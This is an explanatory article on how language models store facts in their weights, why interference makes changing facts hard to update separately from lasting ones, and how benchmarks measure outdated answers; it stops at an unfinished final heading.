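# How language models store facts in their weights, and why lasting and changing facts are hard to separate

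## What parametric memory is and how a model recalls a fact

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text, and it picks up facts in the process. Parametric memory is the knowledge the model stores in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and can recall without looking anything up. Some of these facts will always stay true, while others go out of date within a year or two. People who update a model want to change the second kind without altering the first, so researchers ask whether the weights store the two kinds separately.

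The prompt "Cristiano Ronaldo was born in" has one permanent right answer, Funchal. The right answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" changes over time. It was Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020, an example from Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. A model completes both prompts by the same computation. It turns the words into numbers, passes them through the same layers with the same weights, and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. It has no separate stores for birthplaces and clubs. Theorists also treat the two kinds of fact alike in toy models of recall. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) models "was born in" and "worked at" as two mappings from the same set of people to the same set of cities, and neither mapping includes a date.

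The model recalls clubs and birthplaces with the same computation, but it may still have learned different things about them. Any such difference would have to be in its weights, because the architecture is the same for both.

### The parts of a transformer

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2, an older model, splits the name "Pietro Mennea" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (48 in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2), and each layer has two parts.

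Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. They are the only route between positions, so whatever the last word of a prompt needs to know about the subject must arrive through them. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, transforms each token's vector separately and never looks at the neighbours. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in. If x is a token's vector before a layer, a is what attention contributes and m is what the MLP contributes, then

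x_new = x_old + a + m

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea. A layer's activations are the vectors it produces while the model processes a text. They last only for that run, while the weights persist from one prompt to the next.

After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Next-token training compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. It repeats this over all of the training text.

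To study which facts the weights have retained, researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Cristiano Ronaldo, plays for, Juventus). They turn the subject and relation into a prompt and check whether the model supplies the object. The notation comes from databases, but nobody has found a list of triples inside a model, so the question is how the weights store facts instead.

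### MLP layers as key-value memories

One influential answer starts from a count. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out, and until then few people had asked what they were for. Leaving out small correction terms, such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

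where K and V are weight matrices and f is a simple function that, in the model they studied, turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key. The layer multiplies the incoming vector with every key, and the better the match, the larger the resulting coefficient. Each key has a partner row in V, its value. The output is the sum of all the values, each weighted by its key's coefficient. On this reading a key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value pushes the prediction towards words that tend to follow that pattern.

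To test this interpretation, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer, and sampled ten keys per layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns the passages shared. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often concerned meaning, such as passages about television series. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word a value scored highest matched the next word of the passage that most strongly activated its key in up to 3.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.0004 per cent expected by chance.

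In the same experiments, a layer's output was a sum of hundreds of terms, which counts against the idea that a fact occupies one key and one value, like a word in a dictionary. A typical input activates between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 memories at once, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the word that the whole layer ranks highest is not the top-ranked word of any single memory in it. The key-value formula is still used to describe these layers, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) builds on it.

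### Recall in three stages

Key-value memories describe a single layer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a whole model gets from a question to an answer in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They disabled parts of the computation in GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J to see what failed, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it already answered correctly. They describe three stages, which the prompt "The capital of France is" can illustrate.

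The first stage takes place at the token "France". As the token's vector passes through the early layers, the MLP layers add information associated with the country, presumably such things as Paris, the language and the continent. Geva and colleagues measured this by converting the vector at the subject's last token into its 50 most likely words and counting how many occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share that did rose to nearly half in the upper layers. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers cut this share by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent when they switched off attention instead.

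Meanwhile, attention carries the relation, "capital of", to the last token, "is", where the vector now works as a query. In the third stage, in the middle and upper layers, attention heads at "is" use this query to retrieve the matching attribute from "France", and "Paris" becomes the most likely next word. Blocking the last token's access to the subject in those layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its access to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, which is evidence that the relation arrives before the attribute.

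Just before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector's ranking of words, and the attention output put it first. Geva and colleagues found that attention did this for 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 prompts and MLP layers for 31.3 per cent, with some overlap. In 30 to 39 per cent of the attention cases, the link from subject to answer also appeared in the weights of a particular head, so even in this account facts are not stored only in the MLP layers.

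The enrichment stage matters most for separating lasting from changing facts, because it can put both into one vector in the same form. GPT-J's vector for the American football player Joe Montana favoured "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", but also "retired", which was false throughout his career. On the three-stage account, the relation in a prompt about Ronaldo's club would select clubs from a vector that may contain both Real Madrid and Juventus, and the model would output the one represented more strongly.

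### Later corrections to the picture

The numbers above come from two old models, and the roles of MLP layers and attention are not the same in every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated this kind of test on 17 models. The GPT and LLaMA families followed the same pattern as the two old models, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLP layers. That finding depends partly on the method. One of their tests pointed to early attention, another barely detected its contribution, and they needed a third to decide.

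Other work suggests that recall is less neatly divided into stages. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) summarizes recall as what now seems to be several mechanisms, at the subject, the relation and the last token, whose contributions add up. A toy model in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows how adding contributions can be enough to produce the right answer. One attention head uses the relation to promote every answer of that type, which for the France prompt would mean every capital. Another uses the subject to filter out whatever doesn't belong to France. This leaves Paris, although neither head has looked up the triple.

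Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) present the strongest challenge to the idea that each fact has a neat location, in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For 2,000 facts in each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for the smallest set of layers that the subject's vector must pass through before the model can give the answer. The set averaged about six steps in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and it often skipped layers. For roughly 80 per cent of facts, they also found a second, deeper and longer set that was sufficient. They call the view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". However, they found the second sets only by intervening in the models, and they leave open whether a model uses them in normal operation.

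Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose a different role for the MLP layers in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. In their mathematical model, the subject's vector contains all the answers about it, with one block for each relation, and a small MLP selects the block for the relation being asked about. When they froze a trained MLP and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it answered correctly about facts it had not been trained on, which a lookup table could not have done. Most of their evidence is from small synthetic tasks, so it is unclear how far real models work this way. In this model too, a person's birthplace and employer would get the same kind of block. The rival accounts disagree about where a fact is stored, but none requires a place to store the fact's date.

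### A database row and a weight matrix

A database can have a place to record when a fact starts and stops being true. A row for Ronaldo's time in Madrid might read (Cristiano Ronaldo, plays for, Real Madrid, 2009, 2018), where the last two columns give the start and end years. The next row would have Juventus, 2018 and 2021. The row for his birthplace would leave both date columns empty. Whoever maintains the table can list every row without an end date, or add an end date when a player moves, without changing the birthplace row.

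An MLP layer has two weight matrices, K and V. The same numbers in these matrices are used to recall many facts, so neither matrix has a row just for Ronaldo or a cell just for 2018. Changing the numbers to store one fact can therefore alter others, which is called interference.

Models still learn dates as they learn everything else, as words that make other words more or less likely. One of the keys that Geva and colleagues examined in 2020 responded to passages ending in a time range, such as opening hours. Niwa and colleagues used a dataset derived from Wikidata, a public database, that pairs each question with a year between 2010 and 2020. In their tests, four open models with seven to eight billion parameters could often change their answer correctly when the year in the prompt changed. The weights have no explicit date field that one could look up or edit, and it takes experiments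 to find out whether they contain something that serves part of the same purpose.

### What a label could record

Such experiments are easy to misread, because "a label for time" can mean quite different things.

*Permanence* is how long a fact is likely to stay true. It depends more on the kind of question than on the particular answer. For example, people's birthplaces don't change, but most professional footballers change clubs. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset built on this distinction, with 13 relations that change over time and 22 that don't. Ten of those 22 allow several correct answers at once, such as the countries that border France. The simplest permanence label is a yes or no for whether the fact can change. An expected lifespan would be more precise, since head coaches change more often than capital cities, and even capitals change occasionally.

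The *validity period* is the span of dates during which an answer is correct. In an example from Fierro and colleagues, Gianluigi Buffon was playing for Paris Saint-Germain in 2018 but not in 2023. A model could learn that footballers change clubs without learning when Buffon did, in which case it would have learned the fact's permanence but not its validity period. Adding a date changes a fact's permanence. "Ronaldo plays for Juventus" stopped being true in 2021, but "Ronaldo played for Juventus in 2020" will always be true.

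*Learning order* is when in training the model learned the fact. It depends on the order of the training text, not on when the fact became true. A model trained on an old match report near the end of training may learn about Real Madrid after it has learned about Juventus. It can also learn a newly famous player's birthplace very late, even though that fact never changes. Developers normally shuffle the text for a model's main training, so learning order there is only weakly related to dates. The relation is much stronger in continued pretraining, where developers train a finished model further on newer text with the same next-token objective. Facts that became true recently then tend to be learned recently, and an experimenter can mistake one property for the other. A classifier that can identify late-learned facts from a model's activations has detected learning order. A separate test is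 needed to show whether those activations also reflect the years in which a fact was true, or how long it will last.

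## Why training attaches no permanence label, and why stored facts interfere

Next-token training scores a model only on the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that probability was p, the loss for the token is −log₂ p. The loss is 0 when p is 1, is 1 bit when p is 1/2, and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of this loss over the whole text. The formula has no term for when a sentence was true or how long it will stay true.

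### Seventy sentences against thirty

Suppose the training text contains 100 undated sentences about where a woman named Anna works. Seventy name her old employer, a bank, and thirty name her new one, a hospital. If a model gives the bank probability p and the hospital 1 − p, its average loss on the employer's name is

L(p) = −0.7 log₂ p − 0.3 log₂(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.7. Even the best possible predictor, which matches the text's proportions of 70 per cent bank and 30 per cent hospital, has a loss of 0.88 bits per sentence. A model that gave the hospital 70 per cent would have a loss of 1.37 bits, and one that gave it 99 per cent would have a loss of 4.66. The 99 per cent model would be the most useful to someone who wants to reach Anna at work, but training would raise the probability it gives the bank.

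A real model reaches this optimum only approximately. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) analyzes a single weight matrix whose input vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. At the minimum of the loss, the matrix's predicted probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the data.

If 70 of 100 sentences about France's neighbours name Germany and 30 name Spain, the best predictor again gives 70/30, although both answers are correct and neither is going out of date. Fierro and colleagues point out that training on shuffled text could make it hard for a model to distinguish this case from a changed fact, so their dataset includes unchanging relations with several answers as a control. Sources that disagree about a birthplace would also produce a split. The two probabilities alone don't show whether a fact has changed, has several correct answers or is disputed.

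### How much the year can help

Some text does carry dates, and Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, worked out how much a model can gain from them. They describe each record with three variables: I is the person and attribute, such as Anna's employer; Y is the year; and V is the value, such as the bank. They then compare the lowest loss any predictor could reach with and without the year.

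Without the year, the best predictor gives each value its share of the records, as in the 70/30 example. The loss that remains is the entropy H(V | I), the average uncertainty about the value for someone who knows which fact the record concerns. With the year, the remaining loss is H(V | I, Y). The difference is the conditional mutual information between value and year, given the person and attribute:

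gain = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y) = MI(V; Y | I)

Every record of Anna's birthplace names the same town, so knowing the year removes no uncertainty and the gain is 0 bits. Now suppose she changes employer once, at the turn of a year exactly halfway through her records, and the records are shuffled. Without the year, her two employers, the bank and the hospital, are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The year identifies the employer, so the gain is 1 bit per record, and no model of any size can gain more from the date. In an unshuffled stretch of records from before the change, the year advances but the employer stays the same, so the gain is again 0 bits.

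| Records | Lowest loss without the year (bits) | Lowest loss with the year (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's birthplace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna's employer, one change halfway, shuffled | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anna's employer, a stretch before the change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anna's employer, 70 records before the change and 30 after, shuffled | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| France's neighbours, Germany 70 and Spain 30 in every year | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |

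The bottom two rows are the earlier examples of the employer and the neighbours. Their undated probabilities were identical, but knowing the year provides 0.88 bits of information about the employer and none about the neighbours. A model trained on dated text can therefore lower its loss by treating them differently.

The order of the text affects how strong that reason is at any moment. Shuffling doesn't change the total loss, which is summed over the same records. But a model learns from a limited batch at a time, and in chronological text, neighbouring records about the same person nearly always agree. In Zhao and Zhu's synthetic biographies, the year provided 0.69 bits of information per record in a shuffled stretch and at most 0.01 bits in a chronological one.

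Even a model that gained everything it could from the year would not have a permanence label. If a colleague of Anna's kept one job throughout the records, the year gives 0 bits of information about his employer, just as it does about his birthplace, although he could resign tomorrow. The formula measures only how a fact varied in the records, so it can't show whether the fact will change after they end. The gain also shrinks when other words already indicate the answer. For example, a sentence that mentions Anna's patients points to the hospital without any date.

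### Clues in the wording

To treat the colleague's job as changeable, a model would have to generalize from other people's jobs. It can draw on differences in how people write about jobs and births. A sentence about a job may contain "currently", "since March" or "former", and next-token training teaches the model to predict these words like any others. A model that learns to expect "currently" before "works at", but hardly ever before "was born in", has learned something related to permanence, even though permanence is not part of the training objective. Dated sentences could have a similar effect, because the year helps predict people's employers but never their birthplaces.

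Wording is an unreliable guide to whether a fact can change. "Was born in" and "was employed by" are both in the past tense, but the first describes something that still holds and the second something that has probably ended. "Is" can introduce a country's capital or a team's head coach, though coaches change far more often. Fierro and colleagues tested wording alone with a simple classifier that saw only which words occurred in their question templates. It distinguished changeable relations from unchanging relations with one answer 64 per cent of the time, and from unchanging relations with several answers 60 per cent of the time. Classifiers that read the models' activations did better, which is evidence that the activations carry information about changeability beyond the templates' wording. However, the templates are short sentences written for the purpose, and ordinary text may contain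 stronger clues.

Even with a reliable signal of which facts can change, a developer would still have to update those facts without disturbing the permanent ones. The model uses the same weights to recall Anna's employer and her permanent birthplace, so updating her employer could also change the birthplace it recalls.

### Overwriting one of two stored facts

The simplest model of shared weights is a linear associative memory, a single matrix W that turns a key k into a value v:

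Wk = v

A memory might store two facts with keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1. Their overlap is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Orthogonal keys, meaning keys at right angles, have an overlap of 0.

Let k₁ stand for Anna's employer and k₂ for her birthplace, Leeds. Each value is a list of three scores, for the bank, the hospital and Leeds. At the start the memory is perfect: Wk₁ = (1, 0, 0) and Wk₂ = (0, 0, 1). To record Anna's new job, one adds a correction to W:

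W_new = W + (v_new − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ

The bracket is the desired value, (0, 1, 0), minus the value the memory currently returns, so it is (−1, 1, 0). Multiplying this column by the row k₁ᵀ gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, use a rule of this form, with an adjustable strength, so that a memory can correct associations as well as add them. The rule goes back to the delta rule of 1960.

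For k₁ the rewrite works perfectly and returns (0, 1, 0). For k₂ it gives

W_newk₂ = Wk₂ + (k₁ · k₂)(−1, 1, 0) = (0, 0, 1) + 0.6 × (−1, 1, 0) = (−0.6, 0.6, 1)

Sixty per cent of the change also applies to Anna's birthplace, which the edit was not meant to alter. Leeds still has the highest score, so a simple test of her birthplace would not detect the problem. But its lead over the hospital has fallen from 1 to 0.4, and another edit could eliminate it. In a memory with more dimensions, the key for a colleague's employer could be orthogonal to k₁ and still overlap k₂ by 0.6. If that colleague also moved from the bank to the hospital, the hospital's score for Anna's birthplace would rise to 1.2 and exceed the score for Leeds.

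Ordinary training spreads changes in the same way. When gradient descent trains a linear layer on one example, it adds the product of the example's error signal and its input to the weights, so the effect on any other input again depends on how much the two inputs overlap. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a proof by Irie and colleagues that such a layer is equivalent to its initial weights plus a memory that stores every training input with its error signal. On this view, Anna's old job stays in the memory, and training adds corrections until they outweigh it.

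The damage to Anna's birthplace was avoidable because the memory stored only two facts. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to k₂, so someone who knew both keys could have made the change along that direction, scaled it up to give k₁ the full correction, and kept Leeds unchanged. Practical editing methods try to do something similar with a correction based on the covariance of many keys. To remove the interference completely, though, they need a direction orthogonal to the key of every other stored fact.

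### More facts than dimensions

Schlag and colleagues note that a space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal keys. Once the other facts' keys span the whole space, no direction is orthogonal to all of them, so any change to W alters the output for at least one of those facts.

How small the overlaps can be is a question of geometry. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a known lower bound on the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, among n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions:

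largest overlap ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

If a third fact is added to the two-dimensional memory, the bound is √(1/4) = 0.5, so at least one pair of keys must overlap by half or more, however the three are arranged. The bound can be much lower in larger spaces. For 100,000 keys in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.015, so an edit need not pass more than a percent or two of its change to any one other fact, though it may pass a little to very many of them.

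Overlap lets a neural network represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks, including one with five features to represent in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, with some interference between them.

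This overlap works well for reading because rare features seldom occur together, and so seldom interfere. Rarity offers less protection when someone rewrites a fact. The rewrite changes W, so the change that leaks into a second fact is present every time someone asks about that fact, even if no text mentions the two together.

Large models are in this crowded regime because they must represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, with vectors of at most a few thousand dimensions. Liu and colleagues analysed four families of open models and found strong superposition in all of them. In their theory, the squared overlap between vectors is inversely proportional to the model's width, so doubling the width cuts this interference by about half but never eliminates it.

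Estimates of how many facts a linear memory can hold differ widely. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) puts the noise-to-signal ratio at about n/d for n facts stored in d dimensions, so reliable recall needs roughly as many dimensions as facts. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that such a memory can hold about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, when keys and values are random vectors and each fact has its own answer.

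The two results use different standards of success. With 100,000 random keys in 4,096 dimensions, the noise is about 24 times as strong as the signal, measured by squared length, so a memory that had to return the exact value would fail badly. A language model, however, only has to give the right answer the highest score. The noise is spread over all 4,096 directions, and little of it points towards any particular wrong answer. It typically changes a wrong answer's score by √n/d, or about 0.08, compared with 1 for the right answer.

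Nichani and colleagues also show that avoiding overlap limits how many facts a memory can store. With exactly orthogonal keys, it can hold only d facts, or 4,096 in this example. Storing more requires overlap, so a memory designed to make every fact safe to edit would store far fewer.

### What changes in a real MLP layer

The non-linear function between an MLP layer's two matrices can weaken interference considerably. In the MLP that Nichani and colleagues construct, the function in effect raises each overlap to a power. Squaring reduces an overlap of 0.6 to 0.36 and cubing reduces it to about 0.22, while an overlap of 0.015 falls almost to zero. Large overlaps shrink much less, so 0.95 cubed is still about 0.86.

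*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the linear picture is still useful. Under a mild condition, one can rewrite an MLP exactly as a linear memory whose keys have first gone through a non-linear transformation. Its output is then the signal from the fact being looked up plus cross-talk from all the others, as in the two-key example. The number of facts the paper's version can store grows in proportion to W/log W, the best possible rate, where W is now the number of parameters. Keys that cluster together reduce this capacity.

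Cross-talk can do harm before it changes which answer comes first. Garcia and colleagues placed MLPs that stored a set of facts inside a small transformer. The MLP alone could recall all of the facts as soon as every right answer had any lead at all, but the whole transformer made mistakes until the leads were larger. Attention delivers slightly inaccurate keys, and the inaccuracy can be enough to overturn a narrow lead. If such a model stored Anna's birthplace, cutting the lead of Leeds from 1 to 0.4 could make the transformer answer wrongly even though the MLP alone would still rank Leeds first.

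Adding parameters reduces only part of this interference. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) divides the error in a related type of memory into two terms. The first shrinks as the memory grows. The second comes from how the keys are arranged, and enlarging the memory without changing that arrangement doesn't remove it. The risk to a particular fact therefore depends on whether another fact has a very similar key.

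In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured the overlaps among 128 facts in eleven models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, after applying the covariance correction that editing methods use. They found overlaps in every layer of every model. Most were close to zero, especially in larger models, but a minority were large. In the first layer of four of the models, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. Hu and colleagues conclude that editing that layer to make French Mayakovsky's native language would also make it Bukovsky's.

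They attribute such cases to a close relation between the facts, since both men were native Russian speakers. Spelling may be a better explanation. GPT-J also had an overlap of 1.00 between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from rival companies but end in the same characters. GPT-J's first MLP layer receives each token's vector before attention has added anything from earlier words. If the key comes from the last token of a name, as is usual in editing, two names with the same last token would have identical keys in that layer.

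None of these formulas for interference includes how long a fact stays true. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), reviewing earlier theory, lists token frequency and the correlation between token embeddings as influences on interference. Neither protects a fact because it is lasting. Training a model on Anna's new employer could disturb what it stores about her birthplace more than what it stores about a stranger's employer, just because the prompts about Anna share her name.

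## How models answer when a fact has changed

The most direct test of what a model has stored about a changed fact is to ask it about that fact with web search switched off, so that it has only its parametric memory. Researchers then compare its answer with a dated record.

### TempLAMA and the mixing of years

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues built an early test of this kind, TempLAMA, in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). They started from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata and looked for subjects for which the answer to the same question had changed since 2010. They picked the nine relations with the most such subjects, took the 1,000 most frequent subjects for each, and wrote a separate fill-in-the-blank query, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", for every year with a recorded answer. The set has 50,310 queries covering 11 years.

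They then continued training T5, a Google model, on news articles from 2010 to 2018. One copy, with about 740 million parameters, received all nine years shuffled together without dates. Nine others received a single year each. The shuffled copy did well on questions whose answers stayed correct for a long time and poorly on those whose answers held for less than five years, while the single-year copies showed the opposite pattern. Dhingra and colleagues call the shuffled copy's problem averaging, meaning that text from different years supplies competing answers and the model ends up with low confidence in all of them. When it was wrong, it often gave whichever answer had been more prominent over the whole training period, much as we would expect from the example of Anna's two employers.

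Copies trained on a single year avoided the averaging, but their scores dropped quickly as the year asked about moved away from the training year. The drop was larger for later years than for earlier ones.

All of these scores were low. The shuffled copy scored 28.1 out of 100 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, and a copy trained with the year in front of each text scored only 29.6. T5 is tiny by current standards, so these scores are out of date. The diagnosis of averaging is still relevant because developers still train models on text from many years at once.

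### Current, outdated and wrong answers

A fixed list of right answers goes out of date just as a model does. *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024) avoids this by fetching the answers from Wikidata at the time of the test. For Ronaldo's club, Wikidata returned Al-Nassr as the current answer, together with his earlier clubs and their dates. *DyKnow* counts a model's answer as correct if it matches the latest entry, outdated if it matches an earlier one, such as Juventus, and "irrelevant" if it matches none of them, such as the Los Angeles Lakers.

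Only a model that has learned something about Ronaldo is likely to name Juventus as his current team, but many error counts would treat that answer and the Lakers as the same kind of mistake. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also separates the two errors, calling them "stale recall" and "confabulation", and criticizes earlier classifications for treating both as fabrication.

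Mousavi and colleagues tested 24 models on 130 facts about the leaders of 47 countries, the teams of 28 athletes and the heads of 23 organizations. They checked the responses against answers fetched on 18 December 2023. They asked each question in three wordings and scored generously, counting a fact as correct if any wording produced the current answer, and as outdated if none did but at least one produced a former answer. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

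| Model (release year) | Current (%) | Outdated (%) | Wrong at any date (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 26 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 42 | 47 | 12 |
| GPT-J (2021) | 41 | 46 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 (2022) | 57 | 35 | 8 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 51 | 42 | 7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 80 | 13 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 57 | 36 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct (2024) | 76 | 14 | 10 |

None of these percentages applies to today's models. Except in a few weak models, most of the mistakes were answers that had once been right.

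The generous scoring hides the fact that most of the models often changed their answer when the wording changed slightly. A model that names a player's current club under one wording and a former club under another can recall both, but a test with a single question would have found only one of them.

### Matching past facts to their dates

DyKnow's questions are all about the present. To test whether models know when a fact was true, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues built TimeStress in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025). It contains 2,003 facts that each held for more than three years and ended before 2021. The researchers gave a model the question "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" and recorded the probability it assigned to "Barack Obama". Then they changed the year to 1998. The model wins this comparison if it gives Obama a higher probability for 2011 than for 1998.

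On average, each fact came with 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones, given as years, months or exact days. Each comparison set a correct date against an incorrect one of the same precision. The five most robust of the 18 models did fairly well, with win rates (the share of comparisons won) of 78 to 87 per cent. Ammar Khodja and colleagues also counted the facts for which a model won every comparison. The best model, the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, did so for about 17 per cent of facts when the dates were years, and for 11 per cent when months and days were included. Most of the other models were at or below 3 per cent.

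The 11 per cent counts only the facts for which the model won every comparison, so it isn't the share of facts that the model knows. An average fact involves roughly 270 comparisons, and a model with an independent 99 per cent chance of winning each one would win them all for only about 7 per cent of facts. This is a rough guide to how strict the measure is, because real comparisons for the same fact aren't independent.

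The models' mistakes are better evidence of a weakness. Ammar Khodja and colleagues looked at facts whose dates a model seemed to know, because it preferred the right date in at least 95 per cent of comparisons. Of the wrong dates that still beat a right one, 19 per cent were at least one full validity period away from the middle of the true period, and 6 per cent were at least three. For an eight-year presidency, three periods is 24 years. Someone who knows when Obama was president would immediately rule out 1985. In 28 per cent of cases, success with one kind of date also failed to carry over to another, so a model could be right about every year and still go wrong when the question named a month within one of those years. A model that consistently applied a stored start and end date would not make such errors, so these models, most of them from 2024, seem to have a loose association between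 an answer and a period.

### Facts that changed and facts that merely could have

A football transfer and a mathematical truth differ in many ways besides permanence, so comparing them is a poor test of it. *CHROKNOWLEDGE* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes a group in between. Its dataset, ChroKnowBench, has "dynamic" facts, which changed during the period studied, and "static" facts, which could have changed but didn't. Donald Tusk's position is dynamic because he was prime minister of Poland in 2010 and held other posts later. Stephen Breyer's is static because he was a US Supreme Court justice in 2010, 2014 and 2019. The general-knowledge part has about 8,300 facts of each kind from 2010 to 2023. The dataset also has 27,373 facts from mathematics and common sense that don't depend on time.

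Park and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They counted an answer as fully correct only if the model gave an acceptable reply with each of five different sets of worked examples in the prompt. On dynamic facts, the models did well for earlier years, but their scores fell steeply for recent ones. On static facts, their scores varied less from year to year but were lower overall, although one might expect a constant answer to be easier to learn. The comparison controls for the type of question but not for fame. The two groups contain different people, and those who have held several posts may get more coverage.

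The recent decline also depended on the question format. It was clear when the models wrote the answers themselves, but on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, average scores for general knowledge seemed to rise over time.

### Where a model's knowledge ends

Part of that decline must come from the training cutoff, the date a model's training text ends. Developers usually state this date, but Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMLagBench* that it can be misleading. They wrote 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events between 2021 and 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find dates when the average score dropped abruptly.

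For xAI's Grok 4, the drop came in late 2024 and matched the stated cutoff of November 2024, but when asked, the model gave its cutoff as November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its score fell in September 2023, and the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops. Its average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 until December 2024 and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training data ended at the first drop and that later training added a more limited selection of text.

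Refusals complicate these estimates. The prompt told models to admit when they didn't know, and Grok 4's refusals rose from 6.5 per cent before the boundary to 77 per cent after it. Developers can train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if it has learned about some of them. The test then measures the effect of that training as well as what the model has learned about the events.

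Newer tests allow for a model's knowledge to end gradually. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) use 200 financial questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fit a curve to each model's accuracy, with a high level, a decline and a low level, to date the start and end of the decline. The end date varied between models, and so did the precision of the estimate.

Models' knowledge declines even more gradually in medicine. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 721 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines that had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 per cent of the time and the superseded one 15 per cent. Across the models tested, accuracy fell in a roughly straight line as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Guan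 and colleagues think newer guidelines appear less often in the training text because fewer people have had time to cite them. If so, a model's knowledge of a recent change can be weak even when the change came well before the cutoff.

The same models did much worse when the question named the year of the older guideline, which made the superseded recommendation the right answer. Their accuracy was 25 to 54 per cent of what it had been for current guidelines. Models therefore don't always err towards outdated answers, and can fail to give an old answer even when the question asks for it.

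### Recent models without search

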